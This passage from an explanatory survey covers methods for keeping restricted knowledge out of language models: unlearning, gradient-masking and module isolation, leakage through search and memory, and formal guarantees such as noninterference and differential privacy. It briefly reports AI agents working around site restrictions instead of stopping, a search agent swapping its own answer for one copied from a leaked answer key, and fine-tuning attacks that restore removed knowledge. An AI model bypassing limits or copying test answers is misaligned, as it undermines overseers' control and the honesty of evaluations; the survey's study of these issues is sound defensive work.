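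Even a score of 0.8 would not have been good enough, because any recall below 1 means the fact can still be deduced, and an accuracy of 0.8 means the model lost a fifth of its other knowledge of these people to hide one fact. Most of the lost knowledge was closely related to that fact. In the two larger models, the simplest method kept more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

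A developer can reduce this damage by choosing which facts to delete. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from Harry Potter. A model that has forgotten they are siblings can still infer it if it knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The paper's method prompts the model about a target fact to find chains of other facts that lead to it, and searches the model's activations for related names missing from its answers. A language model then checks which chains imply the target. Finally, the method selects the set of facts to delete that breaks every chain with the smallest total penalty, where a fact's penalty is higher if the model is more confident of it.

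The researchers tested the method on two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion weights. Deleting only the target fact left it easy to infer, while deleting every supporting fact severely damaged the rest of the model's knowledge. Deleting just enough facts to block the chains of inference leading to the target did less damage. But the method can break only the chains it finds, and it searches only for chains up to a certain length.

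Family relationships are also an unusually easy case because a short list of rules covers nearly every deduction. Nobody has such a list for virology. For software flaws, the most important premise is often the program's code, which a user can supply in the context. Even where the rules are known, deep unlearning requires deleting facts that the developer would have let the model keep.

### Setting weights aside for deletion

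With isolation, the developer decides before training where in the model the knowledge will go, and so doesn't have to search for it in the finished model. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment to every weight. The developer can set the gradient to zero for some weights so that the batch doesn't change them, and can therefore control which text affects which weights.

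Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the restricted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

| Training text | Treatment | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | The model uses all its weights, but the gradient is zero for the ordinary ones | Reserved |
| Labelled as permitted | The reserved weights are switched off | Ordinary |
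| Unlabelled | Normal training | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model can still work without them because it was trained on permitted text with them switched off.

The reserved weights absorb much of what the model learns from restricted documents that nobody has labelled, even though these documents can change every weight. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, training on labelled Spanish text had already made the reserved weights useful for predicting Spanish. When the researchers then measured the gradients from Spanish stories without masking, these were larger, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part than in the ordinary part. The ordinary weights still received sizeable gradients, so the researchers think the direction of the changes must matter as well as their size.

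They also measured how much Spanish a model with 64 million weights retained when they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. That percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. With data filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

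Their more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which makes mistakes, and many articles on other topics contain some biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse than both at predicting biology, but better than the more heavily filtered model at the neighbouring subjects.

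The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the heavily filtered model, while the lightly filtered one needed 85 million and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The masked model's small advantage over the lightly filtered one may not come from better isolation, because masking also made it slightly worse at general text. When the researchers compared it with a lightly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match it on general text, the two recovered at similar rates later in fine-tuning. Masking also slowed learning of general text by about 6 per cent, so a developer would need about that much more computation for an equally good model.

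### A removable module for each subject

A developer may want to withhold different subjects from different users. A vaccine laboratory might need virology but not cybersecurity, and a bank's security team the reverse. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for this. It adds a small module for each restricted subject alongside the main part of every layer. In their main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

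When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the main network and the virology module. The module always learns from the text, while the main network learns from it only about half the time. Completely blocking the main network from learning from this text would isolate the subject better but make the full model worse at virology. On general text, training switches on a random module about a fifth of the time so that the main network learns to work with or without one.

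After training, the developer can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run with four modules produces 16 versions of the model. With data filtering, each version would need its own run. In the five versions the researchers compared directly, GRAM came close to data filtering in both what the model could still do and what it could not.

A simpler design trains the main model on filtered data, then fine-tunes a small set of extra weights for each subject. It did about as well as GRAM when all the text had labels, but worse when several subjects were switched on together or when half the training data had no labels. With half the data unlabelled, the simpler design had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects, the same as filtering, while GRAM had 0.60. GRAM's ratio is clearly better, but a model that has made 60 per cent of an unfiltered model's progress through training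 is still far from ignorant of those subjects.

GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But Roland and colleagues ran each of the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's result for virology, the subject it was meant to keep, was also far from the trend.

The researchers also tested only a weak attacker, and they expect that a larger attack would partly restore even a filtered model's missing knowledge. Their attacker had only 512 passages on each subject, or about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks used 600 times as much. The attacker also had the same amount of text for every model, although the larger models had trained on much more. The attack was therefore proportionally smaller for larger models, which is part of the reason they were harder to restore.

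Both kinds of isolation work only if the text to be isolated belongs to a recognisable subject. Moonshot's model became better at hacking largely through ordinary coding practice, which nobody would send to a removable module. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a permitted one.

The technique does work in larger models for some purposes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to isolate a tendency to cheat on tasks, rather than a body of knowledge, while fine-tuning models with up to 32 billion weights.

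### Training against a subject

DETER, a method by Glarou and Jaggi, filters out medical documents and then periodically trains the model against some of them during pretraining. It is not designed to isolate medical knowledge. In their largest model, which has about a billion weights, relearning that knowledge took about 20 times as much training with DETER as with document filtering alone. It took only about 1.5 times as much when they instead applied RMU to the filtered model, and roughly twice as much when they filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents.

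It is not clear why suppression lasts longer when it happens during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the two kinds of training may complement each other, with one opposing medical predictions while the other preserves useful ones. They leave open whether the suppressed model contains less medical knowledge than the filtered one or organises its knowledge in a way that makes medicine harder to add.

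One of their experiments shows why a high loss on the restricted text is poor evidence that a restriction will last. The program that adjusts the weights keeps running averages of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the finished model was far worse at predicting medical text than when each had its own. But nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also did much more harm to the model's performance on biology, so the version with the higher loss before fine-tuning was the worse choice.

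With separate averages, the side effects were small. The billion-weight model's performance on general text hardly changed. Its loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than an unfiltered model's. Filtering alone raised that loss by 0.44, and filtering followed by RMU raised it by 1.13.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | When it acts | What needs labels | Tokens needed to relearn | Main side effect | Largest model |
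|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Documents to remove | 85–92 million (Shilov and colleagues); 0.10 million (Glarou and Jaggi) | Loss of some permitted text | 6.9 billion weights |
| RMU | After pretraining | Samples of restricted and ordinary text | 13 million (Shilov and colleagues); 0.15 million when added to filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | Lower scores on general tests | 34 billion |
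| Deep unlearning | After pretraining | Target facts and the facts that imply them | None given; the tests concern deduction | Loss of permitted facts | 31 billion |
| Selective gradient masking | During pretraining | Some restricted and some permitted text | 92 million | About 6% more computation | 254 million |
| GRAM | During pretraining | Text on each subject | None given; similar to filtering after an attack with 0.5 million | Extra weights in every layer | 5 billion |
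| DETER | During pretraining, with filtering | Documents to remove and to suppress | 2.09 million | Somewhat worse at biology | 1 billion |

The figures for how much data relearning takes come from different experiments, and comparing them across studies would be badly misleading. An attacker appears to need 85 million tokens to undo data filtering in one study and 100,000 in another. In the first, Shilov and colleagues compared their models with one trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles and tested all of them on more articles of the same kind, so an attacker needed a lot of data to catch up. In the second, Glarou and Jaggi set an easier target, an unfiltered model with no special training on the kind of medical papers used to test it, and gave the attacker whichever fine-tuning settings worked fastest.

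Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. In such comparisons, selective gradient masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering and about seven times as well as RMU, and DETER did much better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi list a direct comparison between DETER and selective gradient masking as future work.

Developers also have trouble comparing the methods because they have been tested on models of different sizes. Researchers have tried unlearning on models with more than 30 billion weights because it needs only a finished model and some fine-tuning. Methods that act before or during pretraining require training a new model for every experiment, so the methods that look most durable have been tested only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

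## Knowledge that arrives after training through documents and tools

Data filtering, unlearning and isolation act on a model's weights before release. They do not control the text the model receives during use. If an attached file, a web page or a note saved from an earlier conversation contains the restricted fact, the model can read and use it.

### Reading a fact instead of remembering it

Pretraining teaches a model to use unfamiliar information that appears earlier in its input. A news story might name a small town's new mayor in its first sentence and again in its tenth. A model that has never come across her name can't predict the first mention, but it can predict the second by copying the first, which lowers the loss. Almost every document contains examples like this, so the model becomes very good at picking up such information and reasoning with it. Filtering virology out of the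 training data removes facts about viruses, but the model still learns this skill from the rest of its training text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this weakens their filter for hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 of the hazardous papers. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the context (open-book). The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version.

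Filtered models were less likely to answer correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer, if they also had circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles activations. This makes sense because circuit breaking interferes with any text on the subject, whatever its source. But no model's safeguards held up against fine-tuning combined with access to the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model is therefore more useful to a company that keeps its weights private, and can control who fine-tunes them, than to one that publishes them.

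The open-book questions were easy by design. They show that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, just as someone who has never studied chemistry can copy a boiling point out of a chemistry paper. Following a technical paper without the necessary background is much harder. A filtered model with a search tool may still be far less helpful than an unfiltered one on hard problems, but testing this would require harder questions.

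Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that no method of removal could prevent this. Their example is a model that knows a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and then ask about tigers. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but the model would then get worse at zebras. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after removal and $\hat{X}$ the questions about the removed subject, the claim is that some prompt gives

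$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

This applies even to a model that never saw the data, so a better unlearning method would not help.

The tiger is a convenient example because one sentence defines it. A prompt that taught virology might have to be several textbooks long, and a user who could choose the right passages would already know much of what the developer wanted to withhold. A search tool removes a lot of this protection, because the model can find and select the passages itself.

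Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, since the same text can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. Training a model to refuse can itself reveal information, because if the model declines to discuss one chemical recipe out of many, a malicious user learns which one is worth pursuing.

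### Allowed sites and redacted documents

The simplest restriction on a search tool is a list of sites it may visit, which controls where text comes from but not what it contains. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers, instead of the whole web. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent never visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. On PubMedQA, a test compiled from PubMed's own articles, it visited such a page for 78 per cent of questions, because the curated sources included the answers.

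Blocking a list of sites does not reliably keep their information from an AI system, because the same information is usually available elsewhere. Newspapers quote reports, bloggers summarise papers, and forum users copy out whole passages.

Redacting a document keeps the rest of it useful, but the remaining text may be enough to infer what is missing. In Staab and colleagues' study, GPT-4 could still infer many Reddit users' locations after a tool had removed the place names from their comments. Redaction also protects only one copy of the information. A developer might black out a laboratory's name in an inspection report while a local newspaper names it in a story about the same inspection. If the developer blacks out the descriptions of only those laboratories that handle pathogens, the redactions themselves show which laboratories those are.

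All of these leaks can occur while an agent stays within its limits. But according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Searching the past with a date limit

The best measurements of how search tools leak restricted information come from tests of AI forecasting. Waiting to see whether a model's predictions come true can take years, so researchers often ask about past events and limit the model's searches to pages from before the question opened. Everything that happened later is restricted, and because it is harmless and well documented, researchers can check what gets through.

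El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For each question, they fetched around 100 pages that the filter had let through and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer. The model's ratings matched human reviewers' ratings for 76 per cent of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the disagreements were small.

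| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contained later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gave strong evidence of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Directly revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some leaks came from pages that people had edited after the limit. A question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2017 database of missile tests that included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article. The main text contained nothing later, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on each page would not have caught every leak, because one page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

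A page can even leak an answer through what it omits. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of conflict between the two countries that ran to 2025 and included no war.

A date limit on search results can become less effective over time, even if nobody changes it. About 46 per cent of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the limit, compared with 27 per cent for questions from 2025. The questions differed from year to year, but a likely reason is that websites had had more time to add to the older pages.

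To find out how much the leaks helped, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions that opened after its training data ended. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability $p$ that the model gave and the outcome $o$ (1 for yes, 0 for no):

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any search results and 0.242 with an average of 73.5 clean pages per question. With about five of the most revealing pages instead, it scored 0.108. So the clean pages barely helped on these questions, and a researcher who didn't check for leaks could easily have credited the improvement to good forecasting. But the experiment overstates the effect on a typical test, because the researchers chose questions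 for which Google had returned the answer and removed the dozens of clean pages that would normally surround the revealing ones.

A search tool may leak restricted knowledge through the order of its results, even if none of the pages it returns contain that knowledge. Google ranks old pages with its current system, which reflects what has become important since they were published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found US politics near the top, although the date had no strong association with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspected that later events caused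 these rankings, but could not prove it.

Later knowledge can also reach a model without a search. Companies put standing instructions at the start of every conversation, and Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's instructions for Claude mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. A test question can also give away its answer. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If the model knows the date of the test, it can work out that the answer must be no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes yet. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set had this flaw.

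Telling a model to ignore events after a given date does not work well. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which analysed 2,769 forecasts about past events, attributes this to models being poor at judging which facts they know come from after that date. It proposes instead checking each claim the model makes and having the model rewrite any answer that relies on later facts.

Researchers can also filter the results again after the search. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, does this. Of 10,000 results that had passed its filter, GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 for mentioning events after the date limit. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results. This leak rate is far lower than that of the date filters in El Lahib and colleagues' test, even allowing for different questions and definitions.

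Paleka and colleagues point out that a second filter can also distort the results, because discarding an updated page discards its earlier version too. If the earlier version pointed towards the wrong answer, a forecaster at the time might have believed it, so removing the page makes the model look better than it is. Searching an archive of the web as it was at the time would avoid this. They suggest fixing the rankings with simple word matching or an older ranking model, but warn that the search results may be much worse.

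### Finding the answers to a test

Search can also give an agent the answers to a test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, calls this solution contamination. It occurs when an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers did not intend it to have, and that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. Tests built from past events, such as software bugs that programmers have already fixed, are especially vulnerable because the solutions are online. Contamination can occur even when the test is newer than the model.

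In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents made by Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. For about 3 per cent of the questions, the agents found a copy of the exam, with answers, on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one it had found. When the team blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 per cent.

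Blocking the site was not enough, because papers, blogs and other websites can carry the same questions. A dataset's owner can require people to register before they see it, but anyone who registers can upload a public copy. Han and colleagues also tried allowing only pages dated before each test's release. This relies on the date information attached to each page, so pages without any may get through.

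Answers to older tests tend to be easier to find online. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search agent, on six sets of medical questions. It found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions they used from MedMCQA, a 2022 exam collection (507 of 2,089), but to only 23 of 2,450 from MedXpertQA, which dates from 2025. Even a simple web search can find answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that when 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were searched for, the correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3 per cent of them. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since a short answer can appear on a page about something else. Counting only pages that also repeated much of the question's wording reduced the share to 13.8 per cent.

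Finding answers online doesn't always raise a system's score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it had little room to improve, scoring 97 per cent without search and 99 per cent with it. Tongyi DeepResearch had more room to improve on MedMCQA. When it found an explicit answer, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 19 to 79 per cent by the next step. Part of that rise reflects only the researchers' choice to count a step with no answer as wrong.

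Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised overall scores by up to 4 per cent. The estimate is shaky because it comes from a set of 149 questions for which the agent found only three explicit answers. But the contrast between the two agents matters for restriction, because a leak helps most when the model doesn't already know the answer, and a filtered model is designed not to know it.

### What a session adds up to

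A developer can have a person or a program approve each request that an agent makes. Even if every decision is reasonable, the approvals do not limit what the agent learns in total. Let $Y$ be the restricted fact and $X_1,\dots,X_n$ the results that the agent receives. The chain rule of information theory gives the total:

$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(Y;X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})$$

Each term is the information that one result adds to the results before it. A reviewer who considers a request on its own estimates $I(Y;X_i)$ instead, which can be zero even when the result settles the question, as with the second of the two coin tosses. To limit the total, the reviewer would have to judge each result together with everything the agent already has. The reviewer would also have to limit the number of requests, because a hundred results that each add 0.01 bits can settle a yes-or-no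 question.

Mistakes in approval also add up. A leak rate of 1.37 per cent, as in *OracleProto*, sounds low, but an agent may read a hundred results in one session. If leaks were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0137)^{100} \approx 0.75$$

Leaks probably cluster around certain questions, which would lower this figure, and many would be unrelated to the restricted fact. Still, El Lahib and colleagues found the same kind of accumulation in practice. Only a third of the pages from Google contained later information, but 98.5 per cent of questions had at least one such page on their topic.

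Agents also follow up on what they find. In four of the medical tests, Wang and colleagues' agent was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find a question's answer at any later step once it had found a page with the question's wording but no answer. Part of this increase may be because people have copied some questions more widely than others.

An agent with lasting memory can use what it read in one session in any later session. Suppose that in March an agent reads the laboratories' maintenance schedule and saves the addresses and code names to help plan repairs. In June it reads the safety report. A reviewer who checks the June request sees a document that contains no addresses, but the agent can match the code names to the addresses it saved and work out where the pathogens are.

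A group of agents can do the same in minutes. One reads the schedule, another reads the report, and both send summaries to a coordinator agent. Neither reader has seen both documents, and the coordinator has made no request that anyone could review. Dividing the work also makes leaks harder to notice. If ten agents read ten results each at the same leak rate, each has only about a 13 per cent chance of seeing a leak, but the chance that at least one of them will is still 75 per cent.

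The developer could keep a single record of everything the agents and their memories have received, and check each new result against it. Someone would still have to recognise which combinations matter, and Shumailov and colleagues note that it is hard to foresee what a harmless fact will allow a model to infer. Clearing the memory after every session is simpler, but it makes an assistant less useful, and users can still paste their own notes into the next session.

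## What a guarantee would need

None of the methods described so far comes with a proof that a system lacks the restricted knowledge. Such a proof would need a precise definition of what it means to lack knowledge. Under the strongest definition, a model lacks knowledge of a secret if changing the secret could not have changed which model the developer ended up with.

### The same model whatever the secret

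Let $S$ be the secret and $M$ the trained model. Training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the documents arrive in random order, so the same data can produce many different models. The definition requires each of these models to be exactly as likely under one value of the secret as under any other:

$$\Pr[M=m \mid S=s] = \Pr[M=m \mid S=s'] \quad \text{for all } m, s, s'$$

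The mutual information between $S$ and $M$ is then zero, so no one could learn anything about $S$ from the weights, even with unlimited computing power.

Computer security has a close relative of this property called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it with a machine that several users share. Suppose a general's commands must not reveal anything to a clerk. The machine receives a sequence of commands $\alpha$ from both of them, and then the clerk types a command $a$. Let $\text{purge}(\alpha)$ be the same sequence with all of the general's commands deleted. The machine is secure if the clerk always gets the same response either way:

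$$\text{output}(\alpha, a) = \text{output}(\text{purge}(\alpha), a)$$

For a language model, the secret takes the place of the general's commands, and anyone who uses or inspects the model takes the place of the clerk. Training involves randomness, unlike Rushby's deterministic machine, so the version for training has to compare the probabilities of responses instead of single responses.

Earlier definitions of computer security described a mechanism, such as a rule about who may open which file. Rushby objects that it is easy to build a system that obeys such rules but is obviously insecure. Noninterference instead describes the result, without prescribing a mechanism. A search tool's blocklist has the weakness Rushby describes, because an agent can obey the list and read the same facts on a site that isn't on it.

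Engineers can prove noninterference for some systems by checking single steps. They can do this by showing that states which look alike to the clerk produce the same responses, that those states still look alike after any command, and that the general's commands never change how the state looks to the clerk. Ordinary training fails the last condition because every document that contributes to the loss can change any weight. Selective gradient masking comes close to meeting that condition when every document has a correct label, but an unlabelled document trains the reserved and ordinary weights together.

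### Why a password qualifies and virology does not

Suppose a company generates a 128-bit password at random, and the password influences none of the training data. The model then has the same distribution whatever the password is. An attacker who has the model can only guess, and each guess succeeds with probability

$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

Even a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have only about one chance in ten billion of including the right one.

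The condition that the password influences none of the data rules out indirect traces as well as copies. Websites usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and sometimes these leak. If the hash is in the training data, the data narrows the password down to very few possibilities, perhaps one, even though no copy of it remains, so the mutual information is no longer zero. In practice the password would still be safe, because nobody knows how to reverse a good hash of a random 128-bit password, but this safety depends on the limits of computation.

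Most knowledge about the world fails the condition completely, because facts about the world affect the data. How a virus spreads, for example, affects hospital statistics, travel rules and vaccine orders. To meet the definition, a developer would have to remove every document that people would have written differently if the virus had spread in another way. For a virus that caused a pandemic, this includes much of what people wrote for two years, even on unrelated subjects.

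Mathematical facts cause the opposite problem. The number 333 could not have been prime, so the "secret" has only one possible value and the mutual information is zero for every model, even one that can work out that 333 is not prime. The definition therefore guarantees ignorance only of facts that could have been otherwise.

A developer might accept a small leak. If a model contains at most 0.01 bits of information about a yes-or-no secret whose values are equally likely, nobody can use the model to guess the secret correctly more than about 56 per cent of the time. That would be good enough for many purposes, but proving that the leak is this small requires knowing how the secret relates to everything in the corpus.

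A guarantee also requires a definition of the secret. *Noninterference*, Purdue University's lecture notes on Goguen and Meseguer's paper, divides the work of defining security into stages, including working out what a community needs, writing it as a formal requirement and verifying that a system meets it. The requirement for a password fits on one line, but for virology somebody would have to specify which of thousands of connected facts the model must lack and how well it may guess each one.

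### Retraining without certain records

A developer who can't make a promise about a fact may still be able to make one about particular documents. This is the purpose of exact unlearning. Yoon and colleagues define it by comparing two distributions of models. Let $\Theta_D$ be a model trained on the whole dataset $D$, and let $F$ be the records to forget. Unlearning is exact if

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})$$

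where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution over possible weights and $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is a model trained from scratch without those records. The obvious way to achieve this is to do that training, which is very expensive for a large model. A looser version lets the two distributions differ slightly. In *SoK*, the probability of any set of models may differ by a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$ plus a small amount $\zeta$, and unlearning is exact when both $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ are zero.

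The guarantee limits only the influence of the deleted records, so the model can still contain the same information from the remaining data. If a newspaper withdraws an article revealing that a laboratory handles pathogens, but 40 other newspapers have reported the same thing, a developer can unlearn the article perfectly and the model will still contain that fact.

Even the promise about records is harder to keep than it looks from the formula, because developers select their data before training, and many remove near-duplicates. Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026), in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, study a rule under which each record blocks any similar record that comes later, even if the first record was excluded. Suppose record *a* blocks *b*, and *b* blocks *c*, but *a* and *c* are not similar. The model trains only on *a*. If the owner of *b* then asks for its deletion, nothing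 blocks *c*, so a model trained from scratch would learn from *a* and *c*. Leaving the old model unchanged would therefore break the promise, even though that model never trained on *b*.

The rule was tested on 1,001 records from AskUbuntu, a technical help forum, with 51 thresholds for how similar two records had to be. At 13 of the thresholds, deleting a record that had been excluded from training let another record into training.

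If the developer deletes *a* instead, *b* enters the training set, because it was excluded only for resembling *a*. Exact unlearning can thus replace a restricted document with a near-copy. This still meets the definition, since a developer who had never seen *a* would have trained on *b*.

The definition also describes the model at the moment of deletion, while a developer may care about what happens when someone modifies it. In an experiment with image classifiers, *SoK* compared several approximate unlearning methods with retraining. After small changes to the weights, chosen to bring the forgotten images back, all but one of the methods gave results far from those of the retrained model. The same paper proves a limit on how much such changes can restore if the developer used certified unlearning, which adds random noise while fine-tuning on the remaining data. Such guarantees of resistance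 are rare, but this one covers only changes up to a fixed size, which an attacker can exceed by fine-tuning for long enough.

### Limiting the effect of any one record

Differential privacy offers a promise that a developer can make before anyone asks for a deletion. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give the definition, which they credit to Dwork and Frank McSherry. Let $K$ be any random process that turns a dataset into something public, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by one record, and every set of results $R$,

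$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in R]$$

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most one. If the hospital adds random noise that typically shifts the count by about ten, any published figure is almost as likely with that patient as without. An insurer who reads the figure will treat the patient much the same whether or not the patient was in the data.

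A restricted fact rarely depends on one record. For a group of $k$ records, the definition gives only the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it grows quickly:

| Records that contain the fact | Largest possible change in probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | about 22,000 times |
| 300 | about 10 trillion times |

Suppose a model trained without any of these records would state the fact once in a million attempts. If one record contains the fact, the guarantee keeps the rate below 1.2 in a million. If 100 records contain it, the guarantee allows a rate of up to 2.2 per cent. With more than 138 records, the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer restricts the rate. The actual rate could be much lower than the limit, but the developer has no proof of that.

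Differential privacy is meant to let people learn about large groups while protecting individuals, so Dwork and Naor expect the protection to fade as groups grow and do not regard this as a defect. If 10,000 patients' records show that a drug damages the liver, a model trained with differential privacy is supposed to learn it. This is a problem for a developer who wants to keep a model from learning hazardous biology, because many documents agree on established science.

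A developer could choose a much smaller $\varepsilon$, about 0.0003 to keep the factor at 1.1 for a fact in 300 records. But the definition treats all records alike, so the model could then learn almost nothing from any 300 documents, including permitted ones about a rare disease or an obscure programming language. The developer could apply the limit only to documents about the restricted subject, but would first have to identify them, and could then just delete them instead.

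Differential privacy therefore works well for personal details that appear in a few records, but poorly for a science. It also assumes that the developer knows what counts as one record. If a person's address appears in 50 forum posts and each post is protected separately, the guarantee for the address weakens to a factor of about 150, so the developer would have to group the posts by the person they concern.

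### What outside knowledge can unlock

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet this goal, and they present differential privacy as a less ambitious fallback.

Their example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose her exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, and the published average reveals nothing about her in particular, but anyone who has both can work out her exact height. She need not be in the database, so removing her record would not help.

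The proof turns this example into a general method. A useful release must teach its readers something they could not have guessed, and a person who knows the data can use that something as a key:

1. The person takes the facts that readers will learn from the release and computes from them a random-looking string of bits, $r$, as long as the secret $y$.
2. The person publishes $y \oplus r$, which combines the two strings bit by bit with the XOR operation from the two-coin example.
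3. Anyone who has only the published string sees what looks like random noise. Anyone who also has the release can compute $r$ and recover $y$.

Adding noise to the release does not prevent this. Readers may then learn slightly different versions of the facts, but a technique based on error-correcting codes lets them all compute the same $r$. The attack also needs little computation, provided that someone who has the data can find a secret worth revealing.

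Encryption succeeds where the database fails because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A public database gives users and attackers the same access, as does a public language model, which is only worth releasing if users can learn something from it.

The result applies even to the password that influenced none of the training data. A model's weights are a long string of numbers that nobody could guess. Someone who knows the password could combine it with 128 random-looking bits computed from the weights and post the combined value online. Anyone with the model could then recover the password, even though the weights would still carry no information about it. So a guarantee about the model doesn't cover what people can work out by combining the model with other information.

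Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", and the theorem should not worry developers much in this form, because a person who knows the password and wants to reveal it could just post it. But nobody has to intend harm in the height example, or in the example of the maintenance schedule and the safety report, which share code names for ordinary reasons. If a model has learned the schedule and a user brings the report, the model's permitted knowledge supplies what the report lacks to reveal the secret. The theorem shows that a developer can't rule this out for every document a user might bring. It doesn't show how common such documents are, and for most restricted subjects nobody has measured that.

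### Rationing the answers

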